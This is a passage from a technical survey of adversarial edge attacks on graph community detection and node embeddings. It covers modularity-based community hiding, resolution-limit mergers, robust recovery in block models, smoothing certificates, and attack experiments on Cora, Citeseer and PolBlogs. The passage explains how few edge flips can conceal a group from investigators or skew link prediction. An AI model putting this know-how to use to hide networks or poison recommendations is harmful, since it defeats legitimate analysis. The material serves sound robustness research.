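Fionda and Pirrò (2016), in *From Community Detection to Community Deception*, derived these changes, and those for the other two kinds of flip, as a way to hide a chosen group. The formulas do not include the edge's end nodes, so every new edge between the same two groups lowers modularity equally. Among edges with an end in the hidden group, the best addition joins the groups with the highest total degrees, and the best deletion is inside the group with the lowest total degree. Their algorithm picks whichever of the two lowers modularity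 more and chooses the end nodes at random.

For a large graph the comparison becomes simpler. Let c = I/m be the share of edges inside groups, t = S/(4m²) the share expected by chance, and x = D/(2m) a group's share of all edge ends. Dropping the smallest terms leaves

fall from deletion ≈ (1 − c + 2t − 2x)/m,

fall from addition ≈ (c − 2t + x₁ + x₂)/m.

If all groups have the same total degree, t equals x, and modularity falls by (1 − c)/m for a deletion inside a group and c/m for an addition between groups. The addition then lowers modularity more whenever more than half the edges lie inside groups. For example, if 900 of 1,000 edges lie inside groups, deleting one of them changes the share from 0.9 to 899/999, a drop of 0.0001, while adding an edge between groups changes it to 900/1,001, a drop of 0.0009. Deletions lower modularity more if c is below one half, or if one group holds most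 of the edges and the attacker can change edges only in small groups.

When groups are very unequal, the usual effects of adding edges can reverse. *Optimizing Edge Sets in Networks to Produce Ground Truth Communities* (Kosmas, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where adding an edge inside a group lowers modularity from 0.6753 to 0.6724, and another where adding an edge between groups raises it from 0.1424 to 0.1531.

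### The two triangles after each flip

In the two-triangle graph, I is 6, m is 7 and each triangle has a total degree of 7, so S is 98. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers the score from 0.357 to 5/6 − 74/144, or 0.319. Adding a second edge between the triangles instead, from node 1 to node 6, lowers the score to 6/8 − 128/256, or 0.25, which is 30% below the original.

Has it hidden anything? Six nodes can form 203 different divisions, few enough to check. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, note that the best division never contains a group of one node, which leaves 41. For a division into two groups A and B, the score simplifies to

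Q = (4 × edges in A × edges in B − (edges between)²)/(2m²).

After the addition m is 8, and the triangles score (36 − 4)/128 = 0.25. The alternatives are:

- **One group of six.** This always scores 0.
- **Two groups of three.** Apart from the triangles themselves, no three nodes have all three edges among them. Each group then has at most two edges, so the score is at most (16 − 16)/128 = 0.
- **A pair and a group of four.** The best choice is a pair such as 1 and 2, which scores (16 − 9)/128 = 0.055.
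- **Three pairs.** At most three of the eight edges are inside, and the chance term is at least 1/3, so the score is at most 0.042.

The division into two triangles scores well above these alternatives. It also scores highest if the new edge joins nodes 1 and 4, when the best alternative scores 0.125, or if the edge between nodes 1 and 2 is deleted, when the best alternative scores 0.111. An optimiser that finds the best division returns the same two groups in every case. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, likewise found that the loss of modularity does not track how well an attack disguises the groups.

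### Another division has to overtake the old one

The detected groups change only when a different division has higher modularity on the altered graph. The attack therefore depends on the gap in modularity between the old division and the next-best one, and an edge flip that lowers both scores equally does not narrow it.

Suppose the attacker deletes both edges joining node 3 to its own triangle, leaving only its edge to node 4. The old division now scores 0.22, while grouping node 3 with nodes 4, 5 and 6 gives the new best score, 0.32. Node 3 has changed groups, although the best score fell by only a tenth of its value, a third of the fall caused by the harmless addition.

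A successful attack can also raise the best modularity score. In the second example of Kosmas and colleagues, two paths of three nodes are attached to a clique of ten, and the attacker adds an edge between the paths' free ends. This raises the score of the original division, in which the clique and each path are separate groups, to 0.153. But merging the two paths, which scored 0.138 before the addition and was worse than the original division, now scores 0.166. An attacker looking for edges that lower modularity would have rejected this one.

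Kosmas and colleagues studied the reverse problem. Police may know the roles of people in a criminal network but not all the contacts between them, so the researchers looked for the fewest extra edges that would make the division by known roles the best one. That division must score at least as high as every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The algorithm therefore starts with a short list of alternatives, finds the fewest edges that make the desired division score at least as high as each of them, searches the new graph for a division that still scores higher, and adds it to the list. A faster heuristic prioritizes edges between nodes that are in the same group in the desired division but in different groups in the current best one.

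An attacker can use the same rule to favor a rival division. This task looks easier, since one successful rival is enough to displace the old division. But displacing it may not hide a particular group, because the new best division can regroup other nodes and leave that group intact.

### Merging small groups at the resolution limit

The cheapest rival is often the old division with two of its groups merged. If the groups have total degrees D₁ and D₂ and e edges run between them, merging them changes the score by

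e/m − D₁D₂/(2m²),

which is positive when e is greater than D₁D₂/(2m), the number of edges expected between them by chance. In a large graph this number is often below 1 for two small groups, so a single edge makes the merger worthwhile. This is the resolution limit that Fortunato and Barthélemy found. For two groups with few outside links, they put the threshold at about √(m/2) internal edges each. Groups with many outside links can merge at sizes up to m/4, because they can also have many links to each other.

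The condition does not depend on how the edges inside each group are arranged. Two triangles joined by one edge have total degrees of 7 each, so merging them raises modularity once the whole graph has 25 edges, because 49/(2m) is then below 1. Ten separate triangles have 30 edges in all, and their best division has ten groups and scores 0.900. If an attacker joins two of the triangles with one edge, keeping them apart scores 0.867 and merging them scores 0.874. The best division then has nine groups, and its score is 3% lower than before the attack.

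McDiarmid and Skerman show that, in a graph with m edges, the division with the highest modularity never splits a connected component with fewer than √(2m) edges. Adding one edge between two small components can therefore merge them into one group. Yet they also show that deleting B edges always changes the highest modularity by less than 2B/m. Deleting 100 of Cora's roughly 8,000 edges changes it by less than 0.025, so an operator who monitors modularity for tampering would see very little. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that even without an attacker, a few false edges from a faulty experiment or survey are enough to put two small, unrelated groups together.

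Real graphs offer many opportunities for such mergers. Fortunato and Barthélemy examined published results for a graph of products that Amazon's customers bought together, with 2.5 million edges and 1,684 detected groups. They estimated that over 95% of the groups had fewer than √(2m) internal edges, about 2,200 here, and so might each be several smaller groups combined. In a graph of that size, the expected number of edges between two groups with total degrees of 1,000 each is 0.2, so one edge merges them. If their total degrees are 5,000 each, the expected number is about five, and an attacker starting from no edges would need to add six.

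The condition also helps a group choose where to hide. Dividing both sides by D₁ shows that a group merges with a host when the share of its own edge ends that lead to the host exceeds the host's share of all edge ends in the graph. To merge with a community holding 10% of all edge ends, a group must direct more than 10% of its own there. A small host requires far fewer of these edges but offers fewer other members to hide among.

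A defender can look for smaller groups by running modularity optimisation again within each detected group, ignoring edges to the outside, as Fortunato and Barthélemy did. This split the 9 groups in a yeast gene-regulation network into 57, and most groups in four other networks also had clear subgroups. The check would treat the merged pair among the ten triangles as the six-node graph above, where the two triangles score 0.357 and separate again. Fortunato and Barthélemy caution that the procedure is not safe in general, since it ignores the edges between groups. It also gives an investigator many more groups to examine, even if no one has attacked the graph.

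### Near-equal divisions and repeated runs

Even when a merger lowers modularity, the drop may be very small. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, considered k groups of roughly equal total degree with few edges between them. By the merger formula, combining two of these groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine connected groups, which is 524,288 for k = 20.

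That count includes poor divisions, such as the one that puts all nodes together and has a modularity of 0, but many are good. If the 20 groups form a chain, merging neighbouring groups in pairs, in every possible combination, gives 10,946 divisions, including the original. None has a modularity more than 0.05 below the original's.

This helps an attacker, because it takes few flips to raise one division above another when their scores are nearly equal. By the bound of McDiarmid and Skerman, which also holds for the score of any fixed division, B flips can close a gap of at most 4B/m. In a graph with 8,000 edges, overcoming a gap of 0.005 takes more than ten flips. But if many divisions have nearly equal scores after the attack, the attacker cannot know which one the program will return, and a group missing from one run may reappear in the next.

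A defender can run the algorithm many times to see how much the groups vary, but Louvain runs may explore too few of the alternatives to show this. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower random search that sometimes accepts a worse division to escape a dead end, on a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network. The high-scoring divisions that annealing found differed greatly, even in their largest groups. Louvain's results were much more alike, with the average density of their groups varying less than half as much. Similar results across Louvain runs are therefore weak evidence that no other division scores about as well.

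Newer measurements on Leiden, Louvain's successor, show that runs can agree closely on average while individual groups vary. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) studied unattacked graphs of people, places and ideas that a language model had extracted from documents. The groups detected in these graphs determine which material the model later reads. Ten runs with different random seeds had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.94, where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the sets of nodes retrieved to answer questions overlapped by only 0.73, measured as the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. On a collection of podcasts, the largest group ranged from 780 to 1,069 members.

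Hossain and Sarıyüce also state a theorem that sparse graphs have exponentially many divisions scoring within some margin of the best, and that this margin shrinks as the graph grows. The proof supports only a fixed margin. That margin is about 1.4 when the average degree is 2 and nodes of degree 2 or less count as low-degree, although no division can score above 1. The measurements are therefore better evidence of instability than the theorem.

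The usual way to use many runs is to combine them. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain research, recommends looking for consensus clusters, made of nodes that are repeatedly grouped together. This protects against an attack that only reverses a near-tie in score, because the original group still appears in a good share of the runs. It does not help when every run produces the same wrong grouping. In the ten-triangle example, merging any two neighbouring groups inside the joined pair raises the score, so Louvain ends with the pair merged whatever order it visits the nodes in. Inspecting the merged group would reveal the error, even if a thousand runs had all returned it.

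### What is proved about hardness

All of this concerns the division with the highest modularity, which no practical program is sure to find. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that deciding whether a graph has a division with at least a given modularity is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

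The proof encodes as a graph the problem of deciding whether 3k numbers can be split into k sets with equal sums. The graph has k large cliques and one extra node for each number, and the number sets how many edges that node has to each clique. In the best division, every clique has its own group and each extra node joins one of them. Modularity reaches the required value only if the numbers in each group have the same sum, so anyone who could maximise modularity quickly could also solve the original problem quickly.

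Approximating the best score is also hard in general. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) proves that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best score is NP-hard when a graph may have several edges between the same two nodes. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) notes an exception for certain scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many edges.

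These results limit the owner of the graph but have little bearing on the attacker, who only has to change the output of the program that the owner runs. Separate hardness results concern hiding individuals. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proved that finding the best way to disguise one person's importance is NP-complete, whether importance is measured by closeness to other people or by position on the shortest paths between them. Recovering the person's lost influence afterwards is also NP-complete. For hiding a community, the paper has no such theorem, only a measure of concealment and a heuristic called DICE, which deletes edges inside the group and adds edges to outsiders.

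Fionda and Pirrò call optimal community hiding computationally hard because an exhaustive search would have to try every combination of flips, but this does not rule out a faster method. For a fixed budget, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, so an attacker who can run Louvain could in principle test them all. In practice, even two flips on Cora allow too many combinations to try.

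## What can be guaranteed against changed edges

Altering a few edges can change which groups modularity optimisation returns, but some other methods have proven guarantees against limited attacks. Some proofs assume that a known random process built the graph around hidden groups, and show that an algorithm still finds much of the grouping after an attacker has altered some edges. Others assume nothing about the graph, but guarantee only that the answer to a single question, such as whether two accounts belong together, stays the same if the attacker adds or removes no more than a certain number of edges.

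### A random graph with planted groups

The stochastic block model generates random graphs with built-in groups. In its simplest form, each of n nodes gets one of two labels at random. Each pair of nodes then gets an edge, independently of all other pairs, with probability a/n if their labels match and b/n if they differ, where a is larger than b. The average degree is d = (a + b)/2. The strength of the grouping is λ = (a − b)/(a + b), which is 0 if the labels make no difference and 1 if no edge crosses between the groups. An algorithm has to work out the labels from the edges alone.

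An algorithm cannot label every node correctly if the average degree d stays constant as the graph grows. When d is 3, for example, about 5% of the nodes have no edges, so the graph holds no information about their labels. A more modest goal is weak recovery, which means beating random guessing by a margin that does not shrink as the graph grows. An algorithm that always labels 55% of the nodes correctly achieves it.

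We can guess a node's label from the labels of the nodes r steps away. If the average degree is d, there are about dʳ of these nodes. Each step multiplies the correlation with the original label by λ, so the sum of their labels shifts towards the correct label by about (dλ)ʳ, while random variation in the sum is about d^(r/2). The ratio of the shift to the variation is (dλ²)^(r/2), which shrinks with distance if dλ² is below 1. The condition dλ² > 1 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. In the two-group model, no algorithm achieves weak recovery below the threshold, and fast algorithms achieve it everywhere above. With an average degree of 3, λ must exceed 0.577, so about 79% of the edges must lie inside the groups. With an average degree of 10, about 66% is enough.

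### Long walks and short walks

The first algorithms to reach the threshold count walks whose length grows with the logarithm of n. Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models*, explain that a small dense cluster can distort these counts far out of proportion to its size. In a graph with a million nodes and an average degree of 3, for example, an attacker can connect 20 nodes to one another by adding at most 190 edges. A walk that never turns straight back then has 18 ways to continue at each step inside this clique, against about 3 elsewhere. After ten steps, an edge in the clique has started about 60 million times as many walks as a typical edge. Changing about 0.01% of the edges is therefore enough to make the counts mostly describe the clique.

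Semidefinite programming is less fragile. It looks for the labels that put as many edges as possible inside the groups, and makes the search tractable by letting each label be a unit vector instead of just +1 or −1. One flip changes any candidate solution's score by at most 2, so a few flips cannot raise a bad solution's score far above a good one's. However, the standard proofs need dλ² to exceed a constant larger than 1. In *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized*, Mohanty, Raghavendra and Wu (2024) suggest a likely reason, which is that the best split of a random graph with no groups can cut fewer edges than the planted split of a graph whose groups are detectable. Maximising a score can therefore produce a meaningless split, much as random graphs can have high modularity.

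Ding and colleagues proved that for every d and λ above the threshold, there is a fixed share of edges that an attacker who knows all the labels can add or delete without preventing a polynomial-time algorithm from achieving weak recovery. Researchers had not known whether this was possible even for a share that shrinks to zero as the graph grows. Mohanty and colleagues extended the result to any constant number of groups with a simpler method. It removes nodes of very high degree and then uses walks of constant length, so each changed edge can affect only a limited number of walks.

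Weak recovery may still mean 51% correct. Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, brought the accuracy as close as desired to the best that any algorithm could reach on the unaltered graph, again with a small constant share of edges corrupted and in nearly linear time. Their algorithm estimates an eigenvector of the walk matrix by semidefinite programming, which gives each edge a rough hint about the labels. It then refines the hints by belief propagation, in which nodes repeatedly pass their neighbours an estimate of their own label. (The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the corruption-resistant eigenvector step in a single attempt from the researchers' notes.)

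Belief propagation runs for a fixed number of rounds, which limits how far the damage can spread. With an average degree of 3 and five rounds, one changed edge can reach roughly 3⁵ = 243 nodes. To keep the affected nodes below 1% of a million-node graph, this argument allows only about 41 changed edges. The theorem does not give a figure for the tolerable share, and "constant" here means only that the share does not shrink as the graph grows.

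### Helpful changes that hurt

A monotone adversary may change any number of edges, but can only add edges inside groups and delete edges between them. Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015) proved in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* that these changes can make recovery impossible, even though they seem like they should make the groups easier to find.

The adversary deletes two-step paths that leave a group and return to it through a middle node with no other edges. Suppose a quarter of all edges cross between groups A and B. A two-step path from A through such a middle node ends in A if it stays there or crosses twice, which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Without the double crossings, the share falls to 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.375) = 60%. The algorithm is not given the middle node's label, and the double crossings correctly linked members of the same group.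 Deleting them therefore removes good evidence, even though every deleted edge ran between the groups and each deletion raises the modularity of the true division.

Moitra and colleagues showed that for every average degree above 1, there are graphs above the Kesten–Stigum threshold on which no algorithm can achieve weak recovery after such deletions. Their proof needs extra rules to keep neighbouring deletions from interfering with each other. Their impossibility result is consistent with the result of Ding and colleagues, who limit the share of edges the attacker may change according to how far the graph lies above the threshold.

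Semidefinite programming withstands any number of monotone changes, provided a is above 20 and dλ² exceeds a constant, because each change raises the score of the true labels by at least as much as that of any other solution. Some methods based on eigenvectors also withstand these changes. *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models* (2024) cites a proof for a heuristic by Boppana. An owner may therefore do better with a method that needs stronger groups than with one that works down to the threshold by exploiting the fine statistics of random graphs.

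### When the attacker controls whole nodes

Fake and compromised accounts fit neither of these models well, because whoever runs an account can change all of its links. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection* (Liu and Moitra, 2022), the attacker picks a share ε of the nodes and rewires them at will. The algorithm misclassifies at most a share of about

e^(−C/2) + a constant × ε, where C = (√a − √b)².

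When C is large, the first term is essentially the lowest error possible without an attacker. For example, if a = 36 and b = 9, then C is 9 and the term is about 1.1%.

Earlier algorithms typically reached this accuracy by starting from a rough division and giving each node the label held by most of its neighbours. Liu and Moitra show that corrupted nodes can skew these majority votes until the result is no better than guessing. They use a semidefinite program to find sets of nodes that affect the labels of too many others. The guarantee also holds if a monotone adversary changes the rest of the graph, but the method needs dλ² to be well above 1.

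*Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap for two groups. Guarantees that limit the number of changed edges are too weak against corrupted nodes when degrees are high. An attacker who controls a share μ of the nodes can replace about μdn edges, and altering λdn edges is enough to erase the groups. Near the threshold with an average degree of 100, λ is about 0.1, so edge-based guarantees fail once the attacker controls 10% of the nodes. The new algorithm tolerates a share of corrupted nodes that depends only on how far dλ² exceeds 1, however high the degree.

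For sparse graphs, the same work gives a simpler algorithm that repeatedly removes the node with the highest degree and one of its neighbours, chosen at random. If corrupted nodes caused the high degree, each round removes some of them on average. The corrupted nodes that remain have few edges, so a method that tolerates changed edges can handle them.

Many groups are harder to recover than two. In *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025) consider k equal groups and obtain an error of about e^(−C/k) plus the corrupted share times a polynomial in k. The group strength they require is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which grows as k², by a factor of only a constant times log k. The previous algorithm that tolerated corrupted nodes, by Liu and Moitra, needed a strength that grows as k¹⁰². For ten groups, k² log k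 is about 230, while k¹⁰² is 10¹⁰². The informal statement of Ding, Hua and colleagues' theorem also requires k to be at most n^0.001. As stated, the guarantee therefore needs about 10³⁰¹ nodes even for two groups, more than any existing graph has, though this requirement is probably a convenience of the proof.

### Voting over noisy copies

Jia and colleagues make no assumption about where the graph came from. They use randomised smoothing, which works with any community detection algorithm, to test whether a chosen set of nodes falls in one community. They run the algorithm on many noisy copies of the graph, in which each pair of nodes keeps its status, linked or unlinked, with probability β and flips with probability 1 − β. The majority answer across the copies is the smoothed answer. The certified perturbation size is the largest number of flips by an attacker that provably cannot change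 the smoothed answer, which rules out splitting and merging attacks up to that size.

The guarantee works because the original and the attacked graph can produce the same noisy copies, only with different frequencies. Suppose the attacker flips one pair. Before the attack, the pair has its original status in a share β of the copies, and after the attack in a share 1 − β. All other pairs behave as before. Let p be the share of copies that vote for the winning answer. In the worst case, every dissenting vote comes from copies in which the pair has lost its original status, and the attack makes these β/(1 − β) times as common. The majority survives if

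(1 − p) × β/(1 − β) < 1/2, or p > 1 − (1 − β)/(2β).

The vote share must exceed 0.786 at β = 0.7 and 0.995 at β = 0.99. Heavier noise makes a flip easier to tolerate because the noise would often have flipped the pair anyway.

By the same reasoning, the share must exceed 0.90 for two flips at β = 0.7. The true share is unknown, so Jia and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 10,000 copies with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, that limit is only 0.9993, which at β = 0.7 certifies at most 14 flips, regardless of the graph's size.

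Jia and colleagues also prove that the certified size is tight. For any larger number of flips, some algorithm has the same vote share but a smoothed answer that changes or ties. In the one-flip case, that algorithm could check only the attacked pair of nodes. Louvain does not work this way, so it may well withstand more flips than the certificate guarantees, but proving this would require a theory of Louvain itself.

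Fragile results can also fail certification. In the graph of ten separate triangles, one added edge merged two of them. At β = 0.99, the noise adds an edge between two given triangles in 8.6% of copies. Louvain will usually merge the triangles in those copies, so the share of copies with a different result far exceeds the permitted 0.5%.

The experiments used Louvain on three graphs: emails among 1,005 members of a research institution, co-authorships among 317,080 computer scientists in the DBLP database, and 334,863 Amazon products that customers bought together. The score was certified accuracy, the share of test sets for which the smoothed answer is correct and provably stays correct under up to a given number of flips. Larger sets are easier to split and harder to merge, so their certified accuracy was lower under splitting attacks and higher under merging attacks. A higher β improved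 accuracy without an attack but made it fall faster as the number of flips grew.

In these tests, the attacker can change only the edges among 100 randomly chosen nodes. The noise presumably covered only the 4,950 pairs of those nodes. At the default β of 0.7, noise over all pairs would have added about 15 billion edges to each copy of the DBLP graph, which has about one million edges. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who can link to any node.

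Another practical limit of smoothing is that it gives results only for chosen sets of nodes, not a full division of the graph. Jia and colleagues suggest building a full division by grouping nodes that often end up together across the noisy copies, like the consensus clusters formed from repeated runs. They expect this division to be less accurate than the original algorithm's.

### Noise suited to sparse graphs

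Noise that flips every pair with the same probability can add more false edges to a sparse graph than it has real ones. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, and at β = 0.99 the noise flips about 5,000 of them. If the graph has 3,000 edges, the noise deletes about 30 and adds about 4,965, so more than 60% of the edges in each noisy copy are false. To certify even a single flip, the algorithm would have to give the same answer on 99.5% of these copies. At β = 0.999 the noise adds only about 500 edges, but the required share rises to 99.95%, which 10,000 copies are too few to establish even if the answer is the same on all of them.

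Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, raise this objection to the method of Jia and colleagues and use two noise rates instead of one. The noise deletes each edge with a fairly high probability, such as 0.4, and adds each missing edge with a very low one, such as 0.00002. The certificate then counts added and deleted edges separately. It is also much faster to compute, because only the pairs that the attacker flips affect the result. For a given number of flips, the calculation involves the same few cases whatever the size of the graph.

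Added edges remain hard to certify. Suppose a defense takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the graph, and the noise only deletes edges. An added edge can do no harm in copies where the noise deletes it, so the vote is safe only if the noise deletes all the added edges from more than half the copies. This requires a deletion rate above 50% for one added edge and above 93% for ten, which leaves little of the real graph. Bojchevski and colleagues also found additions the hardest case in their experiments on graph neural networks, and concluded that none of the models was really robust to changed edges.

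They also suggest starting from the graph that the owner sees, which may already contain false edges. If the answer provably stays the same after any five edges are deleted, it is also the answer on the clean graph, provided the attacker added at most five. With noise that deletes 60% of edges and adds none, this guarantee requires a vote share of 96.1%. The approach is suited to defending against attackers who can only add edges.

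*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) builds another certificate on the same two-rate noise. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) points out that this noise protects only against changed edges among existing nodes, and develops a certificate against newly injected nodes, such as fake accounts.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) certifies vectors learned without labels by using noise that only deletes edges. Contrastive learning trains a graph neural network by pulling together the vectors of two altered views of one node and pushing other nodes' vectors away. The certificate guarantees that a node's vector stays closer to its matching view than to any other node. Lin and colleagues prove that this guarantee extends to downstream tasks, and they report 43.96% certified accuracy on the citation network OGB-arxiv when an attacker adds up to ten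 edges.

Their guarantee assumes that the network was trained on a clean graph, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. The certificate of Jia and colleagues does cover poisoning, because it reruns Louvain on every noisy copy of the graph. A similar certificate for DeepWalk would have to refit the vectors, and any classifier that uses them, on each copy. At one minute per fit, 10,000 copies would take about a week.

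### Most of the graph or one small group

The recovery theorems depend on features of the block model that real networks lack. Moitra and colleagues note that random graphs, unlike real ones, have predictable eigenvalues and counts of small patterns. For example, a block-model graph at the Kesten–Stigum threshold with an average degree of 3 contains about five triangles on average, whether it has ten thousand nodes or a million. In the DBLP network, every paper with three authors creates a triangle. Belief propagation relies on such short loops being rare, because it treats the messages from different neighbours as independent.

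Group sizes differ as well. The theorems for corrupted nodes assume groups of equal or comparable size, while the Amazon graph has 75,149 labelled communities, one for every 4.5 products. Liu and Moitra also assume that the algorithm knows the edge probabilities and the corrupted share, or tries many guesses for them.

Even when a graph does come from a block model, the theorems limit only the total number of mistakes. An algorithm that labels 99% of a million nodes correctly still mislabels 10,000, which could include every member of a 50-person group. If those 50 people are the attackers, Liu and Moitra's bound limits the errors they can cause in the rest of the network, but it allows all 50 to be mislabeled because its error term is at least as large as the share of nodes they control.

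A smoothing certificate can apply to a chosen group of any size, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If Louvain had already merged the group into a larger one, the guarantee would apply to that error too. The certified budgets are also small compared with the number of links a group can change. A ring of 30 accounts controls all 435 pairs among its members and every link to outsiders, while 10,000 unanimous votes at β = 0.7 certify 14 flips.

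## Experiments that degrade node embeddings

Attack experiments look for flips that change an answer, whereas a certificate gives a number of flips that cannot. Most experiments on node embeddings use the same few small graphs: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of links between political blogs. The tester alters the graph, refits the embedding, and measures how well a simple classifier sorts papers by field or blogs by political side, or how well the vectors predict hidden edges.

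Budgets on these graphs are hard to compare because researchers count edges differently. Bojchevski and Günnemann list 15,962 edges for Cora, 7,336 for Citeseer and 33,428 for PolBlogs, counting each edge once in each direction. They calculate percentages from the single count, so 250 flips on Cora are 3.1% of 7,981 edges. Sun and colleagues also list 7,336 edges for Citeseer, but they give Cora 2,708 nodes and 2,708 edges. The edge count is probably a misprint, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, count 5,278 edges in a version of Cora with the same number of nodes. A budget of 300 flips is 11% of 2,708 edges but 5.7% of 5,278. Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, put 1,000 flips on Citeseer at 18.74% of the edges, but they are 27% of the 3,668 edges in the single count.

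### Damage to node classification

In 2019 Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their general attack, which uses no labels, on 64-dimensional DeepWalk embeddings. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges, or about 1,000, lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Removing edges from the same graph did much less harm. The effect was far smaller on Cora, where the attack did at most about 5% more damage than the strongest simple baseline.

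Gupta and Chakraborty reran this attack on Cora with 1,000 flips. DeepWalk's micro-F1 was about 0.81 on the clean graph. It fell to 0.73 when they removed the chosen edges and to 0.80 when they removed random ones. But random additions did more damage than chosen ones, lowering the score to 0.74 rather than 0.79. They may have ranked additions directly, which Bojchevski and Günnemann had also found to be the weaker of their two methods. Random additions are also a strong baseline on Cora because the papers fall into seven fields and most random pairs come from different ones.

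Gupta and Chakraborty also built an attack that uses labels. It picks the edge flips that most reduce the fraction of each node's neighbours that have its label. When the attack could both add and remove edges on Cora, it lowered node2vec's micro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.58. The attack without labels lowered it to 0.67, and random flips lowered it to 0.71. A version that was given the labels of only 10% of the nodes, and predicted the rest from a clean embedding, did about as well.

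On PolBlogs, the labelled attack added 1,000 edges and lowered DeepWalk's score from 0.95 to 0.81. Bojchevski and Günnemann reported a larger drop for the same budget, even though their attacker knows less. The size of their drop therefore probably depends on details of the embedding and the classifier, and is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, tested 14 simple attacks that need no optimisation, such as linking nodes of similar degree, on nine embedding methods. On Cora and Citeseer, adding edges hurt classification more than deleting the same number, as long as the budget stayed below about 20% of the edges. At larger budgets, deletions did more harm because little of the graph remained. Attacks that used the labels were not significantly stronger than those that used only degrees. Rewiring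 did the most damage, but each randomly rewired edge uses one unit of budget for two changes, a removal and an addition.

The results also depend on whether deletions are allowed to disconnect the graph. Mara and colleagues found that random deletions left an average micro-F1 of 0.651 when disconnecting the graph was not allowed and 0.612 when it was.

### Attacks on single nodes

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their targeted attack on each node in Cora in turn. The attacker could flip up to d + 3 edges at the target node, where d is the node's degree. The retrained system misclassified 77.89% of targets on average, compared with 33.64% after random flips. Nodes with few edges were the easiest to misclassify. The simple baselines never succeeded against high-degree nodes, but the attack sometimes did.

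Some of these victims would have been misclassified without any attack. If the clean error rate was near the 19% implied by Gupta and Chakraborty's score, random flips raised it by about 15 percentage points and chosen flips by about 59. The budget is also large enough that the attacker can replace the entire neighbourhood of a paper with five citation links, removing all five and adding three false ones. The attacker also knows the victim's true class.

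Real attackers can usually change only part of the graph, so Bojchevski and Günnemann repeated their general attack on Cora with randomly chosen nodes off limits. The attack did less damage as they barred more nodes, but it still did more than the baselines with half of them barred. Even that restriction is mild, because the attacker can still change a quarter of all node pairs, almost a million on Cora. Someone who runs 1% of the accounts in a network can change only about 2% of the pairs, and each includes an account that the operator might recognise as fake.

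### Damage to link prediction

The 2018 experiments by Sun and colleagues produced the largest effects. They removed 15% of the edges to make test and validation sets, added an equal number of unconnected pairs, and let the attacker change anything except the pairs in the target set. The table gives average precision on the test pairs.

| Embedding, graph and action | Clean | 25 chosen flips | 100 chosen flips | 300 chosen flips | 300 random flips |
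|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, Cora, add | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.666 | 0.503 | 0.922 |
| DeepWalk, Cora, delete | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.835 | 0.913 |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer, add | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.601 | 0.433 | 0.942 |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer, delete | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.918 |
| LINE, Cora, add | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.766 | 0.905 |
| LINE, Citeseer, add | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.570 | 0.936 |

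On Cora, 25 chosen additions did as much harm to DeepWalk as 300 chosen deletions, while 300 random additions did no harm. On Citeseer, 300 additions took the score below 0.5, roughly the level of random guessing. Destroying information would only lower the score to about 0.5. The attack lowered it further because it makes false pairs more similar as well as making true pairs less similar, which starts to reverse the ranking.

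To do this, the attacker must know which pairs the tester will score and which of them are real edges. The random and degree-based baselines do not use this information, so the gap between 0.503 and 0.922 reflects both better optimisation and better information. The result on Cora is therefore closer to an integrity attack on the roughly one thousand pairs in the test set than to general sabotage of link prediction. A seller who wants to reach particular customers would know the pairs in advance, unlike a vandal who wants to spoil all future friend suggestions.

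Sun and colleagues also attacked single pairs of nodes, using 32 pairs for each scenario. To raise a pair's similarity, the attack mostly linked each node to the other's neighbours. Simply linking both nodes to those ranked highest by personalised PageRank, which measures importance relative to a given node, worked about as well. If the attacker could not change the two nodes' own edges, the attack linked the neighbours of one to the neighbours of the other, and a few such edges changed DeepWalk's score. On Cora, random edges at the two nodes could lower a pair's similarity by about 0.8, and the optimised attack on DeepWalk did little better.

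### Is it better to add edges or remove them?

Sun and colleagues concluded that adding edges is more powerful than deleting them, but Bojchevski and Günnemann found that deletions had the stronger effect on link prediction. Their attack lowered performance on Cora by almost 10% with about 1,000 flips, or 12.5% of the edges.

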